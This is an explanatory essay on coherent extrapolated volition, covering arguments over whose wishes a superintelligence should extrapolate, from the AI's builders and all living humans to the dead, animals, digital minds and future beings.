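# Whose Wishes Should Count in Coherent Extrapolated Volition

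## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and why must someone choose whose it is?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for the goal people should give a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer and had grown up further together, and it should act only where those improved wishes agree. The AI would work out the wishes itself, from what it knows about human minds. But "humanity" is not exact enough for a program, which needs a definite list of the minds to study. People who accept everything else about CEV can still disagree about who belongs on that list.

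### Volition

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without getting him the diamond. A person's volition is what they would want with better knowledge and reflection, so Fred's volition is box B even though his decision is box A.

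In the box example, the step from one Fred to the other is so short that nobody notices it. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer deciding what code an AI should run. He would need years of education to decide, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he would become. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". It is short if Fred would readily agree with the result once someone explained it to him, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. An extrapolation can also be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", or contradict itself, which he calls "muddle". For example, a person is muddled about bananas if they would refuse one when offered it but complain if they weren't offered one.

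### The definition

His 2004 position was that the "initial dynamic" should implement the CEV of humankind. The initial dynamic is the first extrapolation procedure the programmers write, which its own output may later replace. He words the definition as a piece of poetry, by his own description, and then explains it phrase by phrase:

- "Knew more": people have the relevant facts, as Fred does once he learns about box B.
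- "Thought faster": they have had more time and more brainpower to spend on the problem.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the killing is not part of his volition.
- "Had grown up farther together": the AI models people developing in one another's company, not each one alone in a padded cell.
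- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": where the future depends on choices humanity has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the AI acts on wishes that people strongly share.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": only those desires count that a person would want counted.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure may rewrite or replace itself.

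Coherence turns many volitions into one instruction. It means strong, settled agreement among extrapolated volitions that does not meet strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote because, in Yudkowsky's example, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Blocking an outcome should also take less agreement than bringing one about. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt these rules because they could make the programmers' first draft too hard to amend, and he demoted them to features that people might or might not want to keep. But under any version of the rules, how much agreement the AI finds depends on whom it counts, and a wish may no longer be coherent if a few hundred million firm objectors are added.

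### Why not write down the right values?

CEV is a form of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argues for this approach on the grounds that people may not know what they really want, what is good for them or what is right. He would leave part of the work of finding out to a machine that is better at thinking than they are.

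Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine that Archimedes had built a long-lasting AI with the moral code of ancient Greece fixed in it. The Greeks accepted slavery, so the AI would have kept accepting it. Changing its morals at random would not have helped, since most random changes to an ethical code are for the worse. It would have been better for Archimedes to give the AI a well-posed question whose answer he did not have to know in advance. People today, like Archimedes, are probably wrong about some moral questions and unable to say which.

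A second problem with lists is what they leave out. Yudkowsky illustrates this by supposing that human values have the form U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), with one term for each thing people care about. A programmer who writes ten commandments gives the AI, at best, rough copies V₁ to V₁₀ of the first ten terms. The small errors in those copies are bad, but it is much worse that the other 235 terms count for nothing. If liberty is among the missing terms, the AI will give up any amount of it for a slight gain in safety. Yudkowsky grants that human psychology doesn't really run on utility functions, but the point doesn't depend on the formula.

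The indirect approach moves moral choices into the procedure, where somebody still has to decide what counts as "knowing more" or as a better version of a person. Yudkowsky concedes in his later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, that such terms look complicated and value-laden. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) doubts that reflection reliably improves people. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he points to the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. One philosopher is weak evidence about everyone else, and a lone conclusion that most people strongly oppose would fail the test of coherence anyway. But the example shows that a more considered view need not be a better one, and Baum leaves open how common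 such cases are.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky says the first advanced AI should be a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited jobs people set for it, and that a project's members might agree on CEV as the target for their second. An AI with an open-ended mission of its own is harder to make safe, and CEV is an unusually convoluted mission. In a note added in 2023, he wrote that CEV was probably not a good thing for humans at their present level of intelligence to attempt, even after long deliberation. Since nobody is about to run CEV, the dispute over whose volition counts is about an ideal and what people could agree on ahead of time.

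### The extrapolation base

The extrapolation base is Bostrom's term for the set of minds whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. In *Superintelligence*, he lists cases that the natural choice of base, "everybody", doesn't settle. Does everybody include embryos, or people with severe dementia? If surgeons have cut the connection between the halves of a patient's brain, does each half count separately, and how much weight does it get? It is also unclear whether to include the dead, people not yet born, animals, digital minds (minds that run on computers) and extraterrestrials.

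The split-brain patient differs from the other cases because no one doubts that the patient belongs in the base, only how much weight to give them. Weights matter for ordinary people as well. A reader commenting on Arbital imagines a rich woman, Carol, who wants each person to count in proportion to their current influence. Carol can agree with a democrat about who belongs in the base and still want it to produce a very different future.

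A superintelligence may be better than its programmers at deciding whose volition to extrapolate, but someone must first give it a group to start from. Yudkowsky partly relies on the AI's judgment. He suggests starting with the billions of humans alive today and letting their extrapolated majority decide whether to admit chimpanzees in the next round. But he also says that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Let F(B) be the base that the members of some base B would choose after reflection. The AI can't compute F(B) until someone has given it a B. It could then apply F repeatedly until the base stopped changing, but the final base may depend on the first. Humans alone might decide to keep the vote among humans, while humans and chimpanzees together might decide to keep the chimpanzees. Each group would approve of its own membership, and the AI couldn't work out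 by further computation which group should have been asked. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions may lead to different end points, or that all of them may end in much the same place.

Baum finds the same structure in the history of voting, where women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. He treats CEV as a form of social choice, which derives group decisions from individual views, and says the designers of any such system face three choices they can't leave to the machine.

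Standing is the choice of who is in the group. In CEV, that is the extrapolation base.

Measurement is the choice of how to find out what each member values, and different methods give different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The discount rates range from −6%, at which future gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which future gains don't matter at all. CEV measures idealised values, which requires further choices, such as how long the reflection should last. Yudkowsky wants people to reflect together because he expects that to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone.

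Aggregation is the choice of how to combine the results. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle with no winner. Counting how strongly people feel, as Yudkowsky suggests, can break the cycle, but then someone has to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

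These choices affect one another. "One individual, one vote" sounds fair for a group of adult humans, but Baum observes that it may make little sense if bacteria have standing. Standing can also be manipulated. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, looks at how someone could bias an AI of this kind by changing the society whose values it uses. In its summary of the work, GCRI mentions fertility policy and genocide among the means. A base of "everyone alive on the day" could therefore give someone a motive to change who is alive then.

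Baum concludes that designers who hoped to avoid ethical decisions by deferring to society have not avoided them, and he sees little advantage in this approach over programming in an ethical theory. He seems right about the first point, but on the second he underrates a CEV's ability to revise its own base, since a fixed theory can't revise itself. How much that ability is worth depends on whether a badly chosen base would correct itself, which Baum's argument doesn't settle. He establishes that somebody must choose a starting point, but says less about how much the choice matters.

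### Being extrapolated and being cared about

A being left out of the base can still be protected if those in the base care about it. Suppose the base is all living humans, and a pig on a farm would rather not live in a crate. The AI does not extrapolate the pig, so the pig's wish does not count. Its protection depends on how strongly humans, after extrapolation, object to crates, compared with how much other people want cheap pork. The pig may do very well if enough humans object, but it has no protection if none do. If the pig were in the base, its own aversion to the crate would count even if no human cared, though the other members could still outweigh it.

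Arbital uses this distinction to explain why the base includes only existing humans. People can care about a creature's welfare without giving its volition a share in deciding the future. How well that care substitutes for a share depends on who is doing the caring. About a quarter of all humans are under 15, and Baum thinks that excluding them might not matter much as long as their parents are included, since parents invest so heavily in their children. He is less hopeful about livestock, because farm robots that learned their values only from humans could continue the abuses of factory farming, or worsen them if managers' callousness replaced farmhands' empathy.

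People who don't exist yet are in a weak position too. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, notes that an AI serving present people's preferences will look after future people only if present people care about them, and that this concern probably fades for more distant generations. He would therefore rather base their protection on the idea that they have value in themselves.

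Being included in the base doesn't always benefit someone, either. Yudkowsky worries about an AI extrapolating a six-month-old baby purely from the baby's own mind. He says the idea that babies are meant to become human adults is in their genes and their parents, not in their psychology at that age, so the result might be a very powerful infant. Babies may be better off if the people around them have a say in how they grow up.

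Gabriel states the question of scope without reference to CEV at all. Any AI that is supposed to serve interests needs principles for deciding whose interests count: only those of people now alive, or also those of the unborn, and only those of humans, or also those of animals and other sentient life. A utilitarian AI with no extrapolation in it would need an answer as well. What CEV adds is the further question of whose volition the AI consults, and the main candidates are these:

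| Extrapolation base | Who must rely on the members' care | What the AI has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Everyone else | A single living mind |
| The builders of the AI | Nearly all of humanity, and all non-humans | A small group of living minds |
| All living humans | The dead, the unborn, animals, digital minds | Some eight billion minds, including babies and people who have never heard of AI |
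| All humans who have ever lived | The unborn, animals, digital minds | For most members, little or no record |
| All sentient beings | Nothing that can feel; perhaps ecosystems, if they matter for their own sake | Many minds that cannot answer questions |

The last row is roughly the position of the philosopher Adrià Moret, who calls his variant sentientist CEV. Since 2004, Yudkowsky has held that the group should be all living humans, largely because he thinks the people who happen to program the AI deserve no more say than anyone else.

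## Why count every living human equally, and not the builders, one person or the dead?

The programmers of a superintelligence would be the first people able to choose its extrapolation base, and they could choose themselves. In 2004 Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks", whose skill at programming gives them no claim to decide how everybody else will live. He grants that their technical choices will have huge effects whatever they do, but says that a bird chirping at their window might too. He demands only that they don't use their position to favour themselves. A later post, *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, likewise says that if the builders do the job correctly, it should not matter who they are.

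### Advice with the names deleted

One objection is that people disagree about what is fair, so a programmer's idea of fairness has no special claim to win. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis, who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky responds by asking whoever raises Dennis's case for their own advice, and deleting their name from it before he reads it. The adviser then can't get the world for themselves, and even a completely selfish adviser has no reason to speak up for Dennis, because a policy of giving in to such demands would give the world to Dennis, not the adviser. Yudkowsky adds that he has heard this objection only on Dennis's behalf, never from someone who wanted the world and was ready to defend the claim.

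The rule stops an adviser from writing his own name, but he can still favor himself by writing "all Americans" or "everyone with a doctorate" if he is one. Yudkowsky's second thought experiment closes this loophole by making the adviser and the programmer enemies.

Suppose that al-Qaeda is building the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects that a real attempt would go wrong technically, as most attempts would, so he makes these programmers exceptional. They can solve the technical problems, and they are cautious enough to fear that they are wrong about something important. They keep their usual morals, want Islam to spread across the galaxies, and dread spoiling that future by mistake. They reason as follows:

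1. One of them asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence, so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam. They will then follow that advice themselves.
2. Another suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there. He would never do it, so the advice is useless.
3. They need advice general enough to rescue a person from deep errors he doesn't know he is making, since they may be making such errors too. The best way to persuade him would be to point out that he would want them to follow the same advice.
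4. They therefore tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate a version of himself who knows more and has thought for longer.
5. They can't get him to extrapolate only Muslims, so they ask him to include the whole world.
6. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, which worries them. They ask him to extrapolate far enough for everyone to see the truth of Islam, as they are sure everyone would.

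Yudkowsky, the atheist in the story, takes the advice. He and his enemies can agree on the procedure because they expect very different results from it.

The 2011 post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* rejects this reasoning. It treats the reasoning as a "veil of ignorance" argument, which asks people to choose rules as if they did not know who they were, and replies that no such veil exists. Its author would rather al-Qaeda extrapolated all of humanity than only its own members, but he is happy to judge for himself that al-Qaeda's members are a worse base for extrapolation than humanity, and that Nobel Prize winners are a better one.

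A defender can answer that the programmers really are ignorant, because they know who they are but not which of their moral beliefs are mistaken. That gives them a reason to extrapolate their own wishes further, but not yet a reason to extrapolate anyone else's.

### The deferral argument

One way to include everyone else is to leave the decision to the AI. According to the deferral argument, a narrow base is safe because its members, on reflection, would widen it if widening were right. If the members of any base B would, on reflection, want to include a group X, the AI will discover this and can add X. If they would not, adding X at the start would be a mistake by their own considered standards, and perhaps a permanent one, because the members of X would then have a say in whether X stays. On this argument, it is better to start without X in either case.

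On Arbital, Yudkowsky uses this argument against adding other mammals to the base. He adds in support that one can care about a creature's welfare and still be wary of what its extrapolated wishes might contain. He then observes that both points would equally justify limiting the base to the project's contributors. The reasoning is the same when B is the contributors and X is the rest of humanity.

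The deferral argument also supports extrapolating a single programmer instead of all the contributors. If she would want everyone to count after reflection, an AI that follows her volition will count them. If she wouldn't, she would never recognise leaving them out as a mistake. One mind is also much easier to model than eight billion, so anyone who thinks the deferral argument is enough should extrapolate only one person.

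But a procedure that corrects people "by their own considered standards" corrects only the errors that members of the base would come to see as errors. If the programmer wants the world for herself after all her reflection, the AI will not correct that wish.

The 2011 post rejects a one-person base for the similar reason that the person might be a psychopath. A larger group reduces that risk, but it doesn't have to be very large. One commenter suggests choosing people by lottery. A random sample of 10,000 people would usually match humanity to within about one percentage point on any yes-or-no question, and the AI would have far fewer minds to study. The sample would include one in every 800,000 people, so a tribe of 200 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of having a member chosen. That is a loss for the tribe, but it would rarely change the result. If only the quality of the result mattered,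 extrapolating everyone would be hard to justify.

### Why not the best people?

The 2011 post goes further and argues that a select group would do better than humanity, proposing Nobel Prize winners, preferably excluding those who won the Peace Prize. Scanning the brains of a few hundred willing laureates is practical, while scanning seven billion people, some of whom would refuse, might be impossible or might wreck the social order. If the first attempt produced nothing usable, it would have used up only some money and the laureates' time. Laureates also resemble one another, which would make it easier for the AI to get a coherent answer from them, and according to the post they are more likely than people in general to end up kind. The post calls disenfranchisement "a drop in the ocean" next to the joy and suffering at stake, especially as the initial group may later grow to include everyone,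 which is the deferral argument again.

Commenters criticized the choice of group. One pointed out that laureates differ from other people mainly in being clever, which the extrapolation would provide anyway, and saw no strong link between great science and good character. The commenter who suggested the lottery worried about relying on people with similar backgrounds and "unusually large egos", and about what would happen to those left out. The post's author replied that a universal base protects each person only if the AI is very sensitive to individual objections, in which case it may not be allowed to do anything. This is a fair warning about vetoes, but sensitivity is a matter of degree, and the AI could give weight to the objections of several million people without giving each person a veto.

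Yudkowsky had already answered a similar proposal in 2004, when a correspondent suggested that a rare individual's vision might be what most people would want once they were wise enough. He replied that if most people would come to want it, extrapolating them will find it. He also argued that the AI can't pick out the wise without a standard of wisdom, and that programmers who supplied one would be "taking over the world by proxy". Even humanity's best may not be good enough without extrapolation, and if it can improve them, he asked why it shouldn't be used on everyone.

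His last question assumes that the extrapolation works well on everyone. The 2011 post disputes this because the programmers may do it badly, and it treats a well-chosen starting group as insurance against that. The insurance helps only if people can agree on who the good people are, and the comments under the post are not encouraging. One commenter wants psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and "jerks in general" left out. Another replies that one man's jerk may be another's best mate, then calls him a jerk and asks where this approach gets them.

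### A line that people might agree on

The deferral argument would justify almost any base, so Yudkowsky defends counting every living human equally on the grounds that it is fair and avoids what he calls a "slap-fight" over who gets to rule the world. On Arbital, he argues that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people settle on without negotiating because it stands out to all of them.

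Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's, and needs the support of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. She would have to convince them that her volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs. But if they care about agreement with their own volitions, they will do better to have the AI extrapolate the volitions of all five people.

Agreement is easier because nobody knows yet what the extrapolation would conclude. Yudkowsky gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass by a factor of a million. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and neither would be happy with a figure halfway between. But they could agree to build an AI that works out the mass from the evidence, because each expects the result to match his own figure.

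Some critics doubt that any of this prevents conflict. They say people willing to honour everyone's wishes would not fight anyway, and people who are unwilling have no reason to accept CEV. A partial answer in Yudkowsky's account is that people could agree on CEV early and set up commitments or checks that bind whoever builds the AI later. This would help those who want to cooperate but don't trust one another, though it would do little about Dennis. In 2004 Yudkowsky set aside projects run by people like Dennis, along with those too reckless to fear their own mistakes, and said he did not know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over.

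Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that a group could still gain by keeping others out of the base. Suppose a group has a probability p of winning a race to build the AI, and racing carries a risk r of ruining the future for everyone. Assume for simplicity that losing groups get nothing. By racing, the group can expect p(1 − r) of what it wants. If an AI that counts everyone equally would give it a fraction s of what it wants, sharing is better for it only when s > p(1 − r).

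For a company with 5,000 staff, a 10% chance of winning and a 50% risk of ruin, racing is worth 0.05. If the staff mainly want long, safe and free lives, as nearly everybody does, s may be close to 1 and they should share. If they want the whole world to run on an ideal that few others hold, s may be closer to their share of the votes, which is less than one in a million. They would then do better to race, despite the risk of ruin.

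The Arbital reader who imagined the rich woman, Carol, makes much the same point without the arithmetic. The reader doubts that equal weight for the living is a strong Schelling point, and gives each of the five characters a different proposal:

- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature that an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol wants weight in proportion to current influence.
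- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

One reader comments that the researchers, investors and regulators involved may not have a moral argument, "but they can surely have an argument". The reader says that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural method would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the deal, and that equal weights would give almost all of these people a reason to break it. The reader expects that a much richer future would satisfy people who want happy, normal lives, but not people who care how the rest of the world turns out. A reply points to newly added sections on why everyone is included, and begins "I doubt it will satisfy you".

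The dispute continued in 2025 in the comments on a post called *Moral Alignment*. Habryka argued that the base contains only humans because humans control what AI systems will care about and have to coordinate with one another. On his view, membership reflects power rather than moral worth. Another commenter replied that a real bargain would then give far more weight to heads of state and employees of AI companies, and that he knew of no bargain that had ended with equal weight for everyone in the world. Habryka answered that "one person one vote" is already close to how people govern themselves. He also expected people checking an AI's instructions to insist on simple principles, because complicated weightings are harder to agree on.

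Both views may be right about different situations. Equal weight is an obvious proposal in a public debate held well before anyone can build the AI, but much less obvious when a few governments and companies are negotiating in private and one of them is about to finish building it. Elections are the best evidence that people find equal votes natural, but they have been held inside states, never for the whole world.

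### Who counts as everyone?

People who contributed to the project get the same weight in the base as anyone else, though Yudkowsky would also let them veto the result.

Yudkowsky finds the dead harder to exclude. Some of them did contribute, such as I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s, and their volitions would be less alien than those of other species. He leaves them out because "the people who are still alive" is a simple line that includes everyone in current politics, and the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". If leaving Szilard out is unfair, a large majority of the living can have the AI extrapolate him as well. Deferring the question to the living in this way is more reasonable once fairness among them has fixed the starting base. Yudkowsky does not mention a practical asymmetry. The living could add the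 dead later, but the dead greatly outnumber them, so if everyone had an equal vote from the start, the living might never be able to remove the dead.

"Everyone alive" refers to different people in each century, and all of the dead were once included. Yudkowsky argues that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they should have given it something like CEV rather than a goal such as glorious death in battle. If that CEV had counted everyone then alive, it would have extrapolated the volitions of the Greeks' slaves and enemies too.

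If that AI would have reached the same result as one built today, leaving out the dead does no harm, but the choice of base also matters much less than this dispute suggests. If not, the people who happen to be alive on one particular day will settle questions that people in another century would have settled differently. A commenter on another post, *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, flatly denies that all human values would converge on reflection. Yudkowsky doesn't count on convergence either. In 2004 he thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for everyone to find, and on Arbital he doubts that all humans are even asking the same moral question.

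Extrapolating different generations could give different results even if every generation reasoned well. Each era might settle one more moral question, partly by accident, and all later eras might keep the answer. An AI that extrapolated the ancient Greeks would then have to answer the later questions itself, and its answers might satisfy the Greeks on reflection but horrify people today. A CEV of the people alive now could likewise suit them and still look like an accident of timing to anyone else. In principle, someone could test for this by extrapolating a past population and comparing the result with modern values. A close match would be encouraging, but a mismatch would be hard to interpret because modern values are not the end point of reflection either.

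Some living people are as powerless to protest as Szilard. Yudkowsky includes very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) whom future doctors could revive. He gives four reasons on Arbital. Ignoring powerless living people seems nastier than ignoring powerless dead ones. The people he includes will also be present in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

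Not every reason applies to every case. An uncontacted tribe has no outside relatives to complain on its behalf. Cryonics patients are legally dead, so including them makes the boundary less simple. The first reason is the most important, and it is a moral judgment that would hold even if nobody threatened to fight over the AI.

Infants also raise the question of how much being included does for someone. In 2004, Yudkowsky argued against giving each person a separate AI process that follows only their wishes, partly because he worried about extrapolating a baby from its own mind alone. He has the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want to be rescued in the way others would mean. In a shared base, the baby's volition is one among billions, and what adults want for babies counts too. The extrapolated majority might require every child to grow up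 before choosing what to become, or it might let infants go their own way. Yudkowsky prefers to start with a shared process because it could later split into separate ones, while separate processes would have no common way to undo a mistake in how they were set up.

A baby in the shared base therefore has the same weight as an adult, but how much the adults care mostly determines its chance of growing up normally. Yudkowsky counts it even though it can't negotiate or take offence, because he thinks it would be wrong to leave it out.

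## Should animals, digital minds and future beings be counted directly?

Yudkowsky includes babies in the base but not chimpanzees, although neither can demand a place and both will have to live in whatever future the AI brings about. Even so, in 2004 he listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that people may one day see as crimes, as they now see slavery. But he wanted humans to reach that conclusion through extrapolation, and then to decide for themselves whether chimpanzees should have a say.

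### Letting humans speak for animals

On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three replies to people who would include all mammals. One is the deferral argument, that extrapolated humans will add mammals if including them is right. Another is that animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. He imagines the animals outvoting the humans and choosing a world in which they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

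He relies mainly on the third reply, because the first two would also justify leaving out most of humanity. Some people may not care about animals even after reflection, and those who do can use their own share of influence to protect them. Suppose Vera is a vegan, Ivan is indifferent to animals, and each has one share. If the programmers protect animals in advance, Vera gets something she wants without using any of her share, while Ivan has to use his for everything he wants. Yudkowsky sees no reason for programmers to favour Vera. He also expects that protecting animals would take little influence, since few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence could give people whatever they liked.

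This treats the protection of animals as one of Vera's tastes. If a pig has a claim of its own, protecting it isn't a favour to Vera, and a deal that is fair between her and Ivan can still be unfair to the pig.

Yudkowsky gives much the same answer about intelligent species elsewhere in the universe. Many of them might have wishes as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat other insects alive. Humans can include these species later if that turns out to be a good idea, and the species aren't here to withdraw their support.

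Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of wild animals, asks in *CEV* why the base should include only humans and not animals, the dead, or people who might have been born but weren't. He objects that any line between who counts and who doesn't reflects the values of whoever draws it.

### The CEO, the men and the pigs

The most developed alternative is sentientist CEV (SCEV), which Moret proposes in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023). SCEV would extrapolate the volition of every being that can have good or bad experiences.

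Moret starts from two extrapolation bases that hardly anyone would accept, one containing only the CEO of the company that builds the AI and the other only men. After enough reflection, the CEO or the men might want everybody's interests to count equally, but if they didn't, everyone outside the base would suffer. Moret thinks this risk is a strong reason to prefer a base of all humans, and that the same reasoning favours including all sentient beings over humans alone.

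Moret thinks the case for animals is, if anything, stronger. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, so on reflection men would probably care more about women than humans would about pigs. His main evidence is factory farming, in which humans cause immense suffering for taste and kill most of the animals before they are fully grown. He asks readers to imagine a world where men treated women like that. People there would have less reason to trust men's extrapolated volition than people here do, and he thinks factory farming should likewise lower trust in humanity's extrapolated volition.

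The fact that most people eat meat should somewhat lower confidence that humanity's extrapolated wishes would protect animals, but it is hard to say how much. Most people buy meat out of habit and never see the farms, and extrapolation would at least remove their ignorance. Relying on humans to protect animals is comparable to relying on men to protect women's interests when only men could vote. That comparison is partly hopeful, because men eventually shared the vote with women.

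Moret worries more about "s-risks" (risks of astronomical suffering), events that would cause vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. People who love wild nature might spread it to other planets, and he thinks it plausible that suffering outweighs pleasure in most wild animals' lives. An AI that ignored digital minds might run enormous numbers of sentient subprograms, or simulate human history, including its farms, in enough detail that the simulated animals would suffer.

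He also argues that non-humans are easier victims than the people a CEO would leave out:

- Copying a digital mind would probably cost very little compared with raising a child.
- Wild animals that suffer go on reproducing without anyone's help. Humans in the same state would resist, try to improve their lives, or stop having children.
- A person can say that they are in pain, but it may stay unclear whether an insect or a program is.

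A civilisation could therefore cause suffering on this scale through carelessness alone. Under SCEV, the victims' own wish for the suffering to stop would count, and Moret expects the AI would almost certainly stop it.

Critics reply that Moret assumes what he needs to prove. The suffering of animals is a reason to include them only if animals matter. If humans would agree on reflection that animals matter, a human CEV will protect them, and if not, it is unclear whose values Moret is appealing to. Moret answers that he is writing for people who already accept that all sentient beings matter, and wants to show them what follows. That is a fair answer, but it gives Ivan no reason to agree.

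Moret expects that most people would vote against SCEV, but he denies that it would be undemocratic, on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He also points out that Yudkowsky includes powerless humans, such as young children, on moral grounds. Some past societies would have found it normal to leave out many powerless humans, and Moret says their leaders would have done better to consider the moral reasons than what people around them accepted. Yudkowsky prefers humans partly because they make a simple boundary, but a base of one person is simpler still. Excluding animals can only be important if including them would change what the AI does, and in that case human concern for them is not an equal substitute.

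These replies work well against the charge that including animals is unfair, but they do less to answer Yudkowsky's worry about conflict. A government that refuses to support SCEV won't change its mind on learning that its refusal is unfair to animals.

### Can an AI extrapolate a dog?

CEV is meant to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated. A dog has no wish about how it is extrapolated, so some critics think it makes no sense to ask what a dog's extrapolated volition is.

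Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. For humans and animals alike, the AI would build a model of the mind and give the model more knowledge and better reasoning. A model of a squirrel would gain the abilities that the squirrel lacks, while the squirrel itself would stay the same. Moret admits that nobody has any idea what the improved model would want.

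But the AI has to add much more to the squirrel than to a person. A man who hopes to outgrow his hatred gives the AI some guidance about which changes would improve him, whereas a squirrel gives none. Whoever designs the upgrade therefore also decides what kind of thinker the squirrel becomes, and its "volition" may reflect the designer more than the squirrel.

The AI might not need to extrapolate the wishes of many animals. A nematode worm's goals hardly change, so the AI could use them as they are, and it could tell that a pig dislikes its crate without working out what the pig would want on reflection. But an AI that acts on the pig's present interests is following a rule about animal welfare that somebody wrote for it, and CEV was meant to avoid such rules.

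Moret also considers the danger that predators would push the AI towards violence. He answers that their prey would be in the base too, and that the wish to escape terrible suffering is probably the strongest wish a being can have. The same argument applies to Yudkowsky's god-emperors, whose suffering subjects would outvote them. The argument is weaker against strange wishes that cause no suffering, such as a wish for a world without humans. Since prey greatly outnumber predators, the AI might also have to find tigers something else to eat or let them die out.

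### Minds that don't exist yet

In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that the future might hold octillions of lives, which seem to matter far more than the six billion people then alive. But he said that those six billion "carry the seed complexity", because they will create or become later minds. He concluded that at least some of the key decisions are rightfully theirs, although future generations may rethink them.

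Counting future people directly also raises a technical problem, because who will exist depends on what the AI does. Suppose the AI tries to satisfy everyone it expects to exist after it has acted. It is choosing between two plans for a world of 8 billion people, and for simplicity no animals:

- Under plan A, it fulfils 90% of what each person wants.
- Under plan B, it fulfils only 10%, and uses the resources it saves to create 5 trillion digital minds that want nothing except to look at a blue square, which it shows them.

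If the AI adds up how fully it satisfies each mind, plan A scores 7.2 billion and plan B scores about 5 trillion, nearly 700 times as much. Plan B also scores higher if the AI takes the average, with 99.9% to plan A's 90%. Either way, the AI scores best by neglecting existing people and creating minds that are easy to please.

Moret proposes a different rule to avoid this danger. At each moment, the AI does whatever best fulfils the coherent extrapolated volition of the beings who already exist. If its action creates new beings, it adds them to the base and works out the volition again before its next action. The 5 trillion minds don't count while the AI is choosing, so plan A wins by 7.2 billion to 0.8 billion. The members of the base would also know that any newcomers will get a say, so they have a good reason not to create trillions of minds with trivial wishes.

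The rule solves the problem by giving future beings no say until they exist. If people alive today want to use up something that people in the year 2300 will need, those future people don't count when the AI decides. Until they are born, they depend on the concern of the living, which Gabriel expects to fade for more distant generations. Moret accepts that the AI might begin something that leads to mass suffering, such as seeding planets with wildlife, but he expects it to step in once the victims exist. Stepping in then would help only with harms that the AI can still reverse.

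The rule also fails if someone creates the minds before the AI starts. In *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), the computer engineer Wei Dai imagines a Dr. Evil who learns that a rival project will run CEV in a week. He scans his brain and makes a trillion copies, giving each a slightly different experience so that it will count as a separate person. When the AI extrapolates everyone, the rest of humanity has less than 1% of the weight. Moret's rule would count the copies because they exist when the AI starts. It couldn't rely on the other members to prevent the takeover, since they would already be a tiny minority.

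A human-only CEV has the same weakness if a copy of a human mind counts as human. A commenter on Tomasik's essay suggests that the population from before copying began could decide to give copies less weight or ban them. Someone would then have to pick the cutoff date and explain why a child born the day after it should count for more than a copy made that day.

Digital minds could outweigh humans even if nobody creates them for that purpose. In *Sharing the world with digital minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) discuss digital minds whose claims to resources and influence might be stronger than any human's. If people can mass-produce such minds, and each benefits greatly from few resources, together they could gain far more from a given amount of resources than humans would. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that it won't always be right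 to apply human norms to beings so unlike humans. Equal votes may be one of those norms, since they work among humans partly because nobody can quickly create large numbers of adult voters.

### How much should an ant count?

Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which plausibly covers ants. About 20 quadrillion ants are alive now, or about 2.5 million for every human, so humans would barely affect the result if every included being had equal weight.

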